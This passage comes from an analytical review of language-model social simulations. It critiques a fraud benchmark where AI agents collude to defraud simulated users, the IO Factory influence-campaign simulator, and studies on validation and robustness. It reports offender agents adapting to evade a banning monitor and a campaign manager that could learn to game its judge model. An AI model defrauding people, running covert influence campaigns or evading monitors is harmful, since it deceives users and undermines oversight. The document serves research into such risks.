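|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12% | 12 | 1.2 |
| 200 | 7.5% | 15 | 1.5 |
| 500 | 1.4% | 7 | 0.7 |

They conclude that a lower share of offenders reduces harm. In the first step, from 100 to 200 users, the same ten offenders found slightly more victims, and the rate fell mostly because there were more users to divide by. If each offender finds about one victim, then on a platform with one fraudster per 1,000 users, about 0.1 per cent of users would become victims over the same period. The level of harm therefore depends largely on the ratio of offenders to users, which the designers chose.

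The measured rate also depends on when Ren and colleagues chose to stop the simulation. In one experiment, the population rate was 13 per cent after 50 steps and 18 per cent after 100. In a simulation ten times as large, it rose from 7.4 to 16.5 per cent. They infer that size affects how fast the harm grows more than how large it eventually becomes, but both rates were still rising at step 100.

### One pair of models, several results

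DeepSeek-V3 offenders and Qwen-2.5-32B users, in the standard numbers, appear in several of the experiments with different results.

| Experiment | Population rate | Conversation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons of offender and victim models | 11% | 45.8% |
| Number of offenders per user | 12% | 45.8% |
| Size of simulation, step 50 | 13% | 63.2% |
| Size of simulation, step 100 | 18% | 50.0% |
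| Countermeasures, before any intervention | 15% | 45.8% |

Run length may explain the 18 per cent, but the article gives it only for the experiment on size, so readers cannot tell whether it explains the rest. The other settings appear to be the same. Ren and colleagues set the models' temperature to zero to get "deterministic and reproducible results". At that setting, a model chooses its most probable next word. If the runs were deterministic, identical settings would have given identical rates.

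The conversation rate is also odd, because it is 45.8 per cent in all three cases while the population rate differs. The counts of private contacts imply 24 pairs of offender and user. Eleven successes in 24 pairs is 45.8 per cent, which would fit the population rate of 11 per cent. Perhaps Ren and colleagues reported the conversation rate from one run alongside population rates from others.

Chance could also account for much of the variation. Even if the 100 users were independent, a rate of about 13 per cent would have a standard error of 3.4 percentage points. But then chance could account for some of the article's findings too. Warnings, for example, reduced the population rate from 15 to 10 per cent. The standard error of that difference is

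√(0.15 × 0.85/100 + 0.10 × 0.90/100) ≈ 0.047

or 4.7 points, so the fall of 5 points is only about 1.1 standard errors. If warnings had no effect, a difference at least this large would still occur more than a quarter of the time.

Each condition would need about 350 independent users for a fall of this size to reach two standard errors. But users in the same run aren't independent. If the correlation between users were just 0.03, a run of 100 would count as about 25 independent users, and each condition would need 14 runs. The effect of private coordination is more robust. The difference between 41 and 17 per cent is 3.9 standard errors if users are independent and 1.9 with this correlation.

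### A benchmark of model behaviour

Much of this matters less for the questions Ren and colleagues asked, which were whether agents can collaborate in fraud, what makes them succeed and what might stop them. They have good evidence that agents can collaborate in fraud. They also found that Llama-3.1-405B often chose to do nothing, while the other models rarely refused. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the most cautious of these, refused 0.3 per cent of the time. This finding concerns only the offenders, so it doesn't depend on how realistic the victims are. A developer could use the same test to see whether new safety training works.

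The simulated victims could even be the right ones to study for some purposes. Ren and colleagues mention AI agents that manage social media accounts for their users. If such an agent can also spend money, the relevant risk is its own susceptibility to fraud, and surveying people could not replace testing the agent.

The comparison of offender models needs more care. Ren and colleagues report that success at fraud correlates strongly with general capability, but the correlation across the 17 model versions in their tables is about 0.54, and o4-mini, which has the highest capability score, defrauded only 6 per cent of users. The main results also give a population rate of 17 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4, whereas the safety score in the appendix implies 11 per cent.

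Ren and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark may not capture every aspect of real fraud. But they also say it is designed to "faithfully mirror real-world conditions", which could lead readers to treat the rates as estimates of human losses. To support that reading, they would have to compare the rates with data on people.

### What national surveys measure

Around 1 in 13 adults in England and Wales, or 3.8 million people, were victims of fraud in 2025, according to *Fraud* (2026), a Home Office written answer to a parliamentary question. In Australia, 2.7 per cent of people experienced a scam in 2024–25 and about a tenth experienced card fraud, according to the Australian Bureau of Statistics' *1 in 7 Australians experienced personal fraud* (2026). But Voce and Morgan's *Cybercrime in Australia 2025* (2026) found that 11.4 per cent of 10,593 computer users from online panels had been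 victims of fraud or scams in the past year.

The benchmark's 11 per cent nearly equals Voce and Morgan's figure and is four times the Bureau's scam rate. Neither comparison is of much use in judging the simulation, because the definitions and samples differ so much. Even the two Australian figures are hard to compare with each other.

| | Benchmark | Crime Survey for England and Wales | Australian scam rate |
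|---|---|---|---|
| Time span | A number of simulated steps, often unstated | 12 months before the interview | 12 months before the interview |
| Exposure | One offender per ten users, and everyone acts at every step | Whatever people encountered | Whatever people encountered |
| Population | Simulated adults aged 18 to 65 | People aged 16 and over in households | People aged 15 and over in private dwellings |
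| What counts | Mainly sending money to an offender | Also fraud without contact or loss | Responding to a scam, even just by asking for more information |

Both clicking on a link and submitting personal details can count as being defrauded in the Australian survey, but the benchmark's definition doesn't specify whether either does.

Most recorded fraud is also of a kind that the benchmark doesn't simulate. The Office for National Statistics estimated 4.5 million incidents in England and Wales in its survey for the year to June 2026, and 2.8 million of them were bank and credit account fraud, which often needs no conversation with the victim. A more detailed bulletin from the Office for National Statistics, for the year to March 2025, estimated 4.2 million incidents. Victim and offender had no contact in 79 per cent of them, and when they did, the first contact was online in 32 per cent.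 The nearest counterpart to the simulated frauds is therefore

4.2 million × 0.21 × 0.32 ≈ 280,000 incidents

or about 0.6 per 100 adults in a year, compared with 11 or 41 victims per 100 users in the simulation. Dividing the simulated rate by the difference would not correct it, because the difference combines the victims' gullibility with the number of offenders they meet.

### Survey patterns for calibration

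A modeller who wanted realistic victims could ask the simulation to reproduce several survey patterns together:

- **Types of fraud.** About half of Australian scam victims reported buying or selling scams. The benchmark's dataset has 100 posts for each of its 28 types, so a quarter of the posts concern prizes and grants.
- **Size of losses.** In England and Wales, 70 per cent of incidents with a loss cost the victim less than £250, and 1 per cent cost £10,000 or more.
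- **Differences between groups.** The Australian Bureau of Statistics' *Personal Fraud* (2025) gives scam rates from 2.2 per cent at ages 15 to 24 up to 3.8 per cent at 45 to 64. In England and Wales, people with degrees were more likely to be victims than people without qualifications.
- **First contact.** Where there was contact, it began by telephone in 39 per cent of cases and by email in 13 per cent.
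- **Different scams.** Among Australian scam victims, 91 per cent had experienced only one type in the year.

These patterns would constrain the model more than the overall rate, which the invented models could match despite their different mechanisms. The modeller could calibrate to the Australian data for 2023–24, when the scam rate was 3.1 per cent, and then check whether the model predicts the fall to 2.7 per cent a year later. The language model's training data would have to end before the later figures were published.

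Like SocialSim's records, victim surveys don't show the fraud attempts that people ignored. Twenty attempts per person with a success rate of 1 in 1,000 produce almost the same share of victims as two attempts per person with a success rate of 1 in 100. To tell these cases apart, researchers would also need message logs or a survey that asks about failed attempts.

### Warnings, bans and shared information

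Ren and colleagues tested three countermeasures. For each one, the table gives the population rate before and after, and the difference between the two rates in standard errors, calculated as if users were independent.

| Countermeasure | DeepSeek-V3 offenders | Standard errors | Claude 3.7 Sonnet offenders, without reasoning | Standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings | 15% → 10% | 1.1 | 10% → 8% | 0.5 |
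| Bans | 15% → 3% | 3.0 | 10% → 2% | 2.4 |
| All users share information | 15% → 2% | 3.4 | | |

Chance alone is unlikely to explain the effects of bans and shared information, unless users within a run are strongly correlated. But it could easily explain the effect of warnings. If the rate before the intervention had been 11 per cent, as in the main comparison of models, warnings would have prevented just one fraud.

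Warnings were also at a disadvantage because the platform labelled malicious posts only at the midpoint of each run, too late for anyone who had already paid. In the experiment on size, 13 of the 18 victims had lost money by step 50. On the other hand, the simulated platform had an exact list of the malicious posts, which a real platform does not have.

With warnings, DeepSeek-V3's conversation rate rose from 45.8 to 50 per cent. Ren and colleagues call this a "dangerous signal" that the offenders adapt to warnings. If there were again about 24 chats, the increase is one more successful chat. The increase could also be a selection effect, since those who go on chatting are easier to deceive if warnings make sceptical users leave.

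A monitoring model read the agents' public activity and banned those it judged to be fraudsters. It caught 74.5 per cent of the fraudulent agents run on DeepSeek-V3 and banned no honest users, and in ten runs every banned account was malicious. This is encouraging, but seeing no errors among about 1,000 honest users is still compatible with a true error rate of 0.3 per cent. At that rate, on a platform with a million users, 1,000 of them fraudsters, the monitor would ban 745 fraudsters and about 3,000 honest users.

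To test information sharing, Ren and colleagues instructed some simulated users to warn others whenever they noticed a fraud or fell for one. Instructing half the users worked nearly as well as instructing all of them. Real victims may be less forthcoming. In Australia in 2023–24, about 71 per cent of scam victims were in touch with some authority about the most serious incident, but only 14 per cent were in touch with a social media or selling site. The simulation shows what such cooperation might achieve, but not how to bring it about.

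### Offenders who adapt to a policy

Even if a simulation had perfectly calibrated victims and reproduced last year's fraud, it could still wrongly predict the effect of a new countermeasure, because offenders chose last year's tactics under last year's rules. Economists call this problem the Lucas critique, after Robert Lucas's 1976 argument.

Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, described the usual economic model as

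yₜ₊₁ = F(yₜ, xₜ, θ, eₜ)

where y is the state of the economy, x includes the government's policy, θ is a set of parameters estimated from past data, and e is chance. To evaluate a policy, economists changed x and kept F and θ fixed. Lucas objected that F and θ depend on how people make decisions, and those decisions depend on the policies people expect. A new policy can therefore change the parameters used to predict its effects. Accurate short-term forecasts don't remove the problem, since the parameters may be stable only as long as the policy is.

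Suppose offenders succeed 600 times a year through bank transfers and 400 times through gift cards. A new delay on transfers stops 70 per cent of the transfer frauds. If the offenders carry on as before, 180 + 400 = 580 frauds remain, a fall of 42 per cent. If they move half of their transfer attempts to gift cards and succeed there as often as they used to with transfers, 90 + 300 + 400 = 790 remain, a fall of 21 per cent.

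Something similar may have happened in Australia. Voce and Morgan report that the share of people with a compromised financial account fell from 17.7 to 15.8 per cent between 2024 and 2025, which they think may be partly due to stronger controls at banks. Over the same period, other forms of identity compromise rose from 4.8 to 5.7 per cent. They suggest that criminals may have moved to targets such as telecommunications accounts and government services. (The survey can't show whether the same criminals were responsible.)

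Ren and colleagues also tested how offenders adapt to bans. They banned a fifth of the offenders in each of five rounds and showed the rest what their banned accomplices had posted. The monitor detected fewer offenders, with its rate falling from roughly 90 to about 75 per cent, but still banned no honest users.

But these offenders can adapt only within the simulation's rules. They can't open a new account, phone the victim or move to another platform, so the experiment may underestimate how well real offenders would recover from a ban. A language model may also adapt more quickly than a criminal group that has to retrain its staff, or try tactics that no real group would consider.

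A real policy change would be a better test. Before a bank introduces a payment delay, modellers could calibrate the simulation on existing data and publish a forecast of how much fraud will fall and where it will move. A year later, they could compare both predictions with the bank's records and a victim survey.

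## IO Factory and opinion change set by an update rule

A program can count the payments in a simulated fraud, but it has no such record of opinion change, so the designers of an influence simulation have to define when an opinion has changed and by how much. Olejnik, Dong and colleagues (2026) use an explicit formula for this in *IO Factory*. Three of them also worked on the malicious-swarm article by Schroeder and colleagues, and their system is close to the kind of simulation that article called for.

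The simulated platform has 10,000 "civilians", ordinary users whose opinions the program tracks on a scale from 0 to 10. In campaign runs, 1,000 more accounts spread the campaign's message, and a manager that never posts sends them private guidance. All these agents run on Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google. One campaign tries to raise both trust in Russia and support for eating insects, and another tries to lower trust in public institutions.

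Olejnik and colleagues ran each campaign 13 times and paired every run with a control run that had the same civilians but no campaign accounts or manager. The net shift is the change in the civilians' average opinion in the campaign run minus the change in the control run. It is positive when the difference is in the direction the campaign was pushing.

| Opinion | Campaign's aim | Net shift (0–10 scale) | Exposures per civilian | Exposures that changed the opinion |
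|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support for eating insects | Raise | 0.132 | about 50 | 29.3% |
| Trust in Russia | Raise | 0.130 | about 50 | 33.5% |
| Trust in public institutions | Lower | 0.336 | about 60 | 90.4% |

### From a post to a change of opinion

Suppose a campaign account is about to call a ministry corrupt. The language model proposes publishing a post, and a separate call writes the text. The program checks that the account may post in the current phase of the campaign, then stores the post on the platform. The post may then appear in the feeds of the account's followers, or in other users' search results and trends. If a civilian's encounter with the post meets the criteria for measurement, the program records an exposure.

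A language-model judge then reads the post against a written definition of the opinion. For public institutions, the top of the scale means that they are competent, fair and act in the public interest, and the bottom means that they are corrupt, incompetent or abusive. The judge rates the post's relevance, its stance, its persuasiveness and the judge's own confidence. The program uses these ratings to calculate the change in the civilian's opinion:

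Δ = p · τ · u · r · λ · d · γ

- p is the persuasiveness of the post, according to the judge.
- τ is the civilian's trust in the source.
- u is a weight for how readily this civilian changes opinion.
- r is a repetition weight, which can shrink each time the civilian sees the same post again, down to a fixed minimum.
- λ is the update rate, which the researchers choose for each opinion before the run.
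- d is the direction in which the post pushes the opinion.
- γ is the judge's confidence.

The program adds Δ to the civilian's previous value and limits the result to the range 0 to 10. If p and τ are 0.5, u and r are 1, γ is 0.8 and λ is 0.05, the post about the ministry lowers the civilian's trust by 0.01, for example from 6 to 5.99. The language model playing the civilian never evaluates whether the post was convincing.

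### Doubling the rate doubles the effect

Since λ is the same for every exposure that concerns a given opinion, it can be taken outside the sum. Let S be the total of p·τ·u·r·d·γ over all of a civilian's exposures, averaged across civilians and counted as positive in the campaign's direction. If nobody reaches 0 or 10, the average opinion moves by λS in each run, so

net shift = λ × (S in the campaign run − S in the control run)

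With the exposures and judgements fixed, the net shift is therefore proportional to λ.

In an example with invented values, each civilian has 50 exposures in the campaign run. Fifteen of them push opinion towards the campaign's aim, and the rest have no effect. Each of the fifteen has the values from the ministry example, so the factors other than λ multiply to 0.2, and S is 15 × 0.2 = 3. The control run has only two such exposures per civilian, so S is 0.4, and the difference is 2.6.

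| Update rate λ | Net shift |
|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.013 |
| 0.05 | 0.13 |
| 0.10 | 0.26 |
| 0.50 | 1.30 |

All four rows use the same posts, readers and judgements. The second row happens to match the reported shifts for Russia and insects, but Olejnik and colleagues don't report their value of λ, and they could have obtained a shift ten times as large, or a tenth as large, by choosing a different one.

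Rerunning the whole simulation with a different λ would change the result only roughly in proportion. The manager sees how far opinions have moved and can send the campaign back to an earlier phase if it has missed its goal, so a low λ might lead to more posts. Civilians' opinions also stop moving once they reach the end of the scale.

A wrong rate doesn't change the ranking of two tactics that target the same opinion, but it can distort a comparison between opinions, since each can have its own λ. The larger shift for public institutions therefore doesn't show that people's trust in institutions is easier to change than their trust in Russia. The shift may also reflect a broad definition of which exposures change that opinion, since 90 per cent of them counted.

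### What the p-values measure

All three net shifts have p-values below 0.001. Olejnik and colleagues used an exact sign-flip test, which assumes that the campaign makes no difference, so each pair of runs is equally likely to favour either side. Thirteen pairs have 2¹³ = 8,192 possible combinations of signs. If every pair favours the campaign, the two-sided p-value is 2/8,192, or about 0.0002, and it stays below 0.001 after a correction for testing three opinions.

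This is a better test than the one Orlando and colleagues applied to pairs of posts, because it treats the run as the independent unit. But it measures only how consistent the runs are. If λ were a hundred times smaller, a shift of 0.13 would become 0.0013 in the fixed-exposure calculation, and the p-value would be the same. The runs also all use the same formula, language model and judge, so they would agree even if people responded quite differently.

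### A control with neutral accounts

The control runs have 10,000 accounts and the campaign runs have 11,000. A thousand extra active accounts would change the platform even if they had no agenda, because their posts would displace others in the feeds and give civilians something else to react to. They would also give the judge more text in which it could wrongly detect a political direction. The net shift combines these effects with the effect of the campaign's message.

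A better control would add 1,000 neutral accounts that hold the same network positions and post as often as the campaign's accounts, but about cooking or sport. Another version could have them discuss public institutions without taking sides. If neutral accounts lowered trust in institutions by 0.1 compared with the existing control, the campaign's message would account for 0.236 of the 0.336 drop.

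The software already has a "silent-control" mode that skips the campaign's narratives and content, but silent accounts don't fill anyone's feed. Readers could also mistakenly think that the accounts were present but idle in the existing control, because Olejnik describes it in *How we built and ran the first fully autonomous information operation* as the same setting "with the campaign inactive".

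A field experiment shows that this kind of control can matter. For *How social media creators shape mass politics*, Chmel, Kim and colleagues (2025) recruited 4,716 Americans aged 18 to 45 and encouraged some of them to follow five progressive-minded creators on Instagram, TikTok or YouTube for about five months before and after the 2024 election. A placebo group followed creators who almost never mentioned politics. With the strongest incentives, participants used social media about 10 per cent more, and the placebo group became more conservative. The researchers think this was most likely because these fairly liberal participants spent more time in a right-leaning online environment. Without the placebo group, they could not have separated the creators' influence from the effect of spending more time online.

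### A language model as the measuring instrument

The formula relies on the judge for p, d and γ. Judging whether a post is hostile to public institutions is a fairly ordinary reading task, but judging how persuasive it is may be much harder. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) tested this using a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and publicly mark any reply that changes it. Eight language models were given 3,016 pairs of replies, each with one successful and one unsuccessful reply, and were asked about each reply separately.

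The models were right in 54 to 59 per cent of cases, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance. They also erred in opposite directions. Half the replies had succeeded, but GLM-4.7 judged that about a third had, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite that about 80 per cent had. Replacing one model with the other in a simulation could change the measured effect severalfold.

Using several models as judges would not necessarily solve this, since Chen, Chen and Li found that the models agreed with one another considerably more than with people. They gave too little weight to emotional appeals, which are common in propaganda, and too much to signs of credibility. (Gemma was not among the eight models, and arguments on a debating forum differ from campaign posts.)

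Olejnik and colleagues plan to calibrate the judge against human annotations, which should help with relevance and stance but would be only a partial remedy. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, warn that how persuasive a message seems is rarely correlated with how much it changes attitudes. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* likewise notes that improving people's opinion of a message doesn't necessarily change their minds. To calibrate p, researchers would have to measure people's opinions before and after they read the posts.

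The manager makes the judge's errors more serious because it adjusts its guidance based on the measured changes in opinion. Over time, the campaign could learn to write posts that score well with the judge but wouldn't persuade people. The same language model appears to write and judge the posts, which may make this easier.

Asking each simulated civilian for a new opinion after every post, the obvious alternative, has its own problems. Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, had 391 people in Britain read three Reddit comments on each of three topics, then simulated every participant with six language models. The models changed their stance more often than people did, but by smaller amounts, and they couldn't predict which comments people would find convincing. They did better when given the person's actual starting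 opinion, but over several rounds a simulation could drift away from realistic opinions even if it began with them. In *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025), people who argued with a chatbot moved only 0.12 points more than people who read fixed statements, a difference that could easily be chance, while the chatbots moved 1.2 points. The advantage of a fixed formula over such easily swayed agents is that anyone can see and change its assumptions.

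### Evidence from a real campaign

Data from real campaigns could help to set λ. The best available study is *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023), which surveyed 1,496 American Twitter users several times during the 2016 election campaign and collected the posts from the accounts they followed. It found that a few users received most of the Russian campaign's posts, and it detected no link between exposure to those posts and changes in attitudes or votes.

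The respondents had an average of about 450 posts from the Russian campaign in their feeds over eight months. But a tenth of them received 98 per cent of these posts, and the rest averaged about 10 each. The heavily exposed respondents were mostly strong Republicans, who already tended to support the candidate the campaign favoured. Even in the last month, when the campaign was most active, respondents received 25 times as many posts from national news media as from the campaign.

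Eady and colleagues could rule out a relationship with exposure larger than 0.2 standard deviations for 17 of 18 attitude outcomes. If opinions on IO Factory's scale had a standard deviation of 2 points, that limit would be 0.4 points, more than any of the simulated shifts. In the invented example, any λ from zero to about 0.15 would produce a shift below that limit. The study therefore gives a rough upper limit on λ but can't identify its value.

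Even the upper bound is uncertain, because exposure was not randomized and Eady and colleagues could see which posts were in a user's feed but not which ones the user read. They studied only Twitter, and they note that the campaign's largest effect may have been to convince Americans that it had worked.

A modeller who used these data would have to reproduce how concentrated exposure is, as well as its average. Under IO Factory's formula, the concentration would hardly affect the average opinion, because 5,000 different posts seen by one civilian shift that average as much as 50 seen by each of a hundred civilians, until someone reaches the end of the opinion scale. In reality, the five-thousandth post presumably changes a person's opinion very little.

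### Experiments on AI persuasion

Random assignment is possible when participants agree to it. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with language models, most of which were instructed to persuade. Chen, Kalla and colleagues compared chatbots with persuasive videos in two experiments with 10,417 participants. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* describes a test by Lin and colleagues on more than 2,300 Americans before the 2024 election.

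| Study | What people saw | Immediate shift | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Conversation with GPT-4.5 | 10.5 points out of 100 | 36–42% after a month (measured for GPT-4o) |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | One 200-word message | about 7 points out of 100 | Not reported |
| Chen, Kalla and colleagues, first experiment | Conversation with a chatbot | 0.36 on a five-point scale | 0.21 after five weeks |
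| Chen, Kalla and colleagues, first experiment | Three-minute video of a teacher | 0.35 on a five-point scale | 0.20 after five weeks |
| Science News | Six-minute chat in favour of the opposing candidate | 2.3 to almost 4 points out of 100 | about a third after a month |

*AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on the same study, is the source of the last durability entry. It also reports larger effects on a ballot measure in Massachusetts.

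Hackenburg and colleagues found conversation 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than a fixed message, but Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found no clear advantage for interactive or personalised messages over a generic one. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) attributes much of the variation between studies to context. IO Factory also includes trust in the source, and *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* supports this choice. It found that chatbots were less persuasive when people thought them politically biased.

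### From a survey to a feed

Setting λ so that one simulated post has the effect of one 200-word message in the experiment could overstate the post's effect. The participants were paid to take part, had nothing else competing for their attention and gave their opinion straight afterwards, whereas most users of a feed scroll past most posts. Chen, Kalla and colleagues separate persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and accepting it, and a survey experiment measures only acceptance. When they advertised on Meta's platforms, offering a dollar for a political conversation with a chatbot, 8,253 users saw the advertisement and 73 wrote at least two messages.

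They also asked 12 experts how large the effect of a video in their survey would be if it ran as an unskippable YouTube advertisement. The median answer was 14 per cent of the survey effect, with a range of 1 to 60 per cent. The table applies these percentages to a message that moves opinion by 0.7 points on a 0–10 scale, and keeps the earlier invented exposures and judgements.

| Feed effect as a share of the survey effect | Shift per post | Required λ | Net shift from the whole campaign |
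|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (no adjustment) | 0.70 | 3.5 | 9.1 |
| 60% (highest expert estimate) | 0.42 | 2.1 | 5.5 |
| 14% (median) | 0.10 | 0.49 | 1.3 |
| 1% (lowest) | 0.007 | 0.035 | 0.09 |

Without an adjustment, the campaign would move the average opinion by 9.1 points on a ten-point scale, which is absurd. The experts' estimates of λ still span a 60-fold range, and so does the predicted shift, because it is proportional to λ. Extra runs can't reduce this uncertainty, just as they can't reduce the uncertainty about the effect of social distancing in CovidSim.

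Only the lowest estimate stays below the rough ceiling of 0.4 points from the Russian campaign. The formula itself may be at fault, so this does not show that the lowest estimate is the best one. The formula reduces the effect of seeing the same post again, but it counts a new post with the same argument in full. It also has no term for forgetting, although more than half of the effect of a conversation disappeared within a month in the largest experiment. With both corrections, a larger effect per post could be compatible with a small effect from the whole campaign.

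Field experiments avoid part of the problem. In the study by Chmel and colleagues, participants watched the creators' videos in their own feeds over several months, and their policy attitudes ended up about 0.1 standard deviations from the placebo group's. But they earned money for correct answers to quizzes about the creators and knew whom they were following, so the result doesn't transfer directly to covert accounts either.

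*The Influence of the Vocal Few* (2026) comes closer to the measurement needed for calibration. It ran posts as Facebook advertisements with two real users' comments already attached, and viewers didn't know they were in an experiment. A parallel survey experiment measured beliefs using the same posts and comments. If researchers could also survey the Facebook users afterwards, they could replace the experts' guesses with the ratio of the effects in the two experiments. They could use harmless posts, such as ones about public health, though the ratio might be different for propaganda.

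### Uses of the recorded chain

Olejnik and colleagues state that their results "do not estimate real-world persuasion or operational effectiveness", and that claims about the outside world would need calibration, sensitivity analysis and comparison with real observations. In a blog post, Olejnik makes bolder claims, announcing "the first fully autonomous information operation" and saying that comparing the runs measured the operation's effect, without repeating that the scale is internal to the simulator. The evidence does support the claim that language models can plan, write, distribute and adapt a simulated campaign without a human choosing each action, although the designers specified the goals, the phases and the permitted actions.

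The most useful part of the system for other researchers is its record. IO Factory stores the link from each change in opinion back to the judge's ratings, the exposure, the post and the account. With those records, an analyst could recalculate the net shift for any λ, or add forgetting to the formula, without calling a language model again. Testing another judge would mean rating the stored posts again but not rerunning the campaign. (Neither shortcut captures how the manager would have reacted to different measurements.)

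Defenders could also use the record to see where a countermeasure takes effect. Suppose a change to the feed halves the number of times civilians encounter campaign posts. An analyst could check whether the campaign accounts respond by posting more, and whether civilians then see the same claims through other users' posts. Both questions are about exposure, so the answers depend much less on λ or on how the judge scores persuasiveness. Olejnik and colleagues list moderation and counter-campaigns as future work and have not yet published such a test.

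## What reviews and robustness audits of language-model simulations found

Olejnik and colleagues ran each IO Factory campaign 13 times, which is unusual in this field. Larooij and Törnberg's *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation* reviewed 35 studies with interacting language-model agents and found that most relied on a single run.

### How researchers validated 35 simulations

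Larooij and Törnberg searched Scopus, a database of academic publications, on 27 March 2025. They got 209 results, then looked for further studies in the reference lists. They kept a study if language models generated the behaviour of several agents, the agents influenced one another, and the aim was to reproduce human social behaviour. These criteria excluded digital twins that answer surveys without interacting with one another.

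| Main method of validation | Studies |
|---|---|
| Comparison with well-known social patterns, such as echo chambers | 14 |
| Judgement by experts, crowd-workers or language models | 12 |
| Comparison with human data | 12 |
| Comparison with another model | 2 |
| Internal consistency | 1 |

(Some studies had more than one main method, so the numbers add up to 41.)

Larooij and Törnberg found that 22 of the 35 studies relied mainly on "subjective" assessments, a category that includes loose comparisons with known social patterns as well as believability. Fifteen studies had no other kind of evidence. Only 12 used human or language-model judgement as a main method. *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (Zhao, Pham and Vincent, 2026) therefore describes the result too narrowly when it cites the review as showing that 22 studies used believability as their main test.

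Reproducing a well-known pattern and convincing human raters are both weak, subjective evidence that a simulation is realistic. Agents may reproduce the pattern because the language model's training data described it. Human raters often can't tell simulated conversations from real ones, even when a statistical comparison finds clear differences. The agents' messages tend to be longer, more polite and more articulate than real ones. Some researchers even asked GPT-4 to judge whether text came from a person.

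A comparison with human data can also test the wrong thing. Larooij and Törnberg give the example of a simulation of how a feed algorithm affects users. Matching the style of real posts would be little evidence that the simulation gets those effects right, so researchers should compare what simulated and real users share or whom they follow. Similarly, realistic scam messages aren't evidence that a fraud simulation has the right number of victims.

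Only one person classified the studies, and many were preprints that may have changed since. The search also took place before Ren, Orlando, Olejnik and their colleagues published their simulations of misuse, so the counts don't include that work.

Cost helps explain the single runs. In the review's example, 100 agents each act 10 times in each of 100 steps, so one run needs 100,000 model calls. With only 100 tokens (about 75 words) going in and out per call, a run would have cost $5 on OpenAI's cheapest model in June 2025 and $100 on GPT-4.1. Testing ten values of each of two parameters, with ten runs per combination, takes 1,000 runs and would have cost $5,000 or $100,000. (The review gives the larger figure as half a million dollars, which doesn't follow from its own prices.)

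### Results that depend on the format of a prompt

Researchers who run a simulation once can't know how much the result depends on incidental choices. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) measured this dependence in two simulations, with 30 runs per condition.

The first was a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect in each of ten rounds. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. The persona always described the agent as strategic and keen to maximise its payoff, but the description was written as plain prose, a bullet list or a table.

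When two GPT-5.2 agents played each other, they cooperated 76 percentage points less often with the bullet list than with the prose. The largest gap between formats was about the same for Claude Haiku 4.5, around 36 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash and about 1 point for DeepSeek-V3.2. Testing only DeepSeek would therefore have shown almost no effect of format.

An agent playing against an opponent that always cooperates earns 3 points in a round if it cooperates and 5 if it defects. GPT-5.2 earned 2.00 points more per round with the table than with the prose, which is the largest difference possible. It must therefore have defected in practically every round with the table and cooperated in practically every round with the prose.

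Describing the choices in moral terms, as cooperating fairly or exploiting the other player, also increased cooperation. Changing how the prompt displayed earlier rounds made little difference.

In the second simulation, 100 agents with fixed opinions on AI regulation posted and replied on a social network. Lengthening the feed from 5 to 10 posts raised the share of interactions that were between agents on the same side from 54 to 57 per cent. That share was 46 per cent in the network with the fewest links between like-minded agents and 54 per cent in two networks with more such links. Neither how often agents became active nor how many rounds they remembered had a significant effect.

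The network results are less certain than they may appear from the 30 runs per condition. Ye and colleagues also built four networks that had about as many like-minded links as the middle one but differed in which agents had the most connections. The share in these four was between 69 and 76 per cent, even though one had its connections assigned at random. If each condition used a single fixed network, as seems likely from the description, the 30 runs don't measure how much results vary between networks of the same type.

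### What an audit would require

Ye and colleagues want the amount of testing to depend on the claim, rather than a fixed test that every study must pass before publication. An exploratory study should at least show that its result doesn't come from one prompt, random seed or model. Researchers who claim to have found a mechanism should also vary the personas, memory, rules of interaction, environment and measures. Claims about policy need the most testing. In every case, researchers should report what they varied and what they left untested.

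Their checklist, TRAILS, covers 13 kinds of choice. Eight concern the design, such as the language model, the network or who may interact with whom. The other five concern how the program presents the same situation to the model, including the format, the order of instructions and which agent speaks first. (Their own experiments did not test the order of speaking.)

Sensitivity to changes in the prompt isn't always a fault. People might also cooperate more if defection were called "exploitation", so an effect of that wording limits where the finding applies. But putting a description of people's character in a table shouldn't change their willingness to cooperate. If it changes how much the agents cooperate, the result reflects how the simulation was implemented.

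Ye and colleagues agree that every research method is sensitive to something, but they point out that other fields have developed standard ways to deal with it. Even a thorough audit can show only that a result is stable, not that it is correct. Audits can also be expensive. Testing three formats and three wordings in four models, with 30 runs of each combination, takes 1,080 runs, which would cost $5,400 to $108,000 at the review's prices of $5 to $100 per run. Ye and colleagues therefore suggest starting with the choices most likely to affect the particular claim.

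### Producing a pattern and explaining it

A stable simulation may still produce the right pattern in the wrong way. Zhao and colleagues borrow an example from the philosopher Carl Craver, in which two sticks marked with logarithmic scales multiply numbers correctly but don't show how people multiply. To make this distinction usable, the researchers propose a four-level scale, which they illustrate with a simulation of political polarisation.

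| Level | What the modeller adds | Polarisation example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A working simulation | Agents post and reply while researchers watch |
| 1 | A defined outcome that the simulation produces | Opinions separate into measurable clusters |
| 2 | A hypothesis linking parts of the simulation to real causes | Users engage with posts they agree with, and the feed promotes those posts |
| 3 | Evidence for the hypothesis | Surveys supply the starting opinions, and weakening the feed's effect reduces polarisation |

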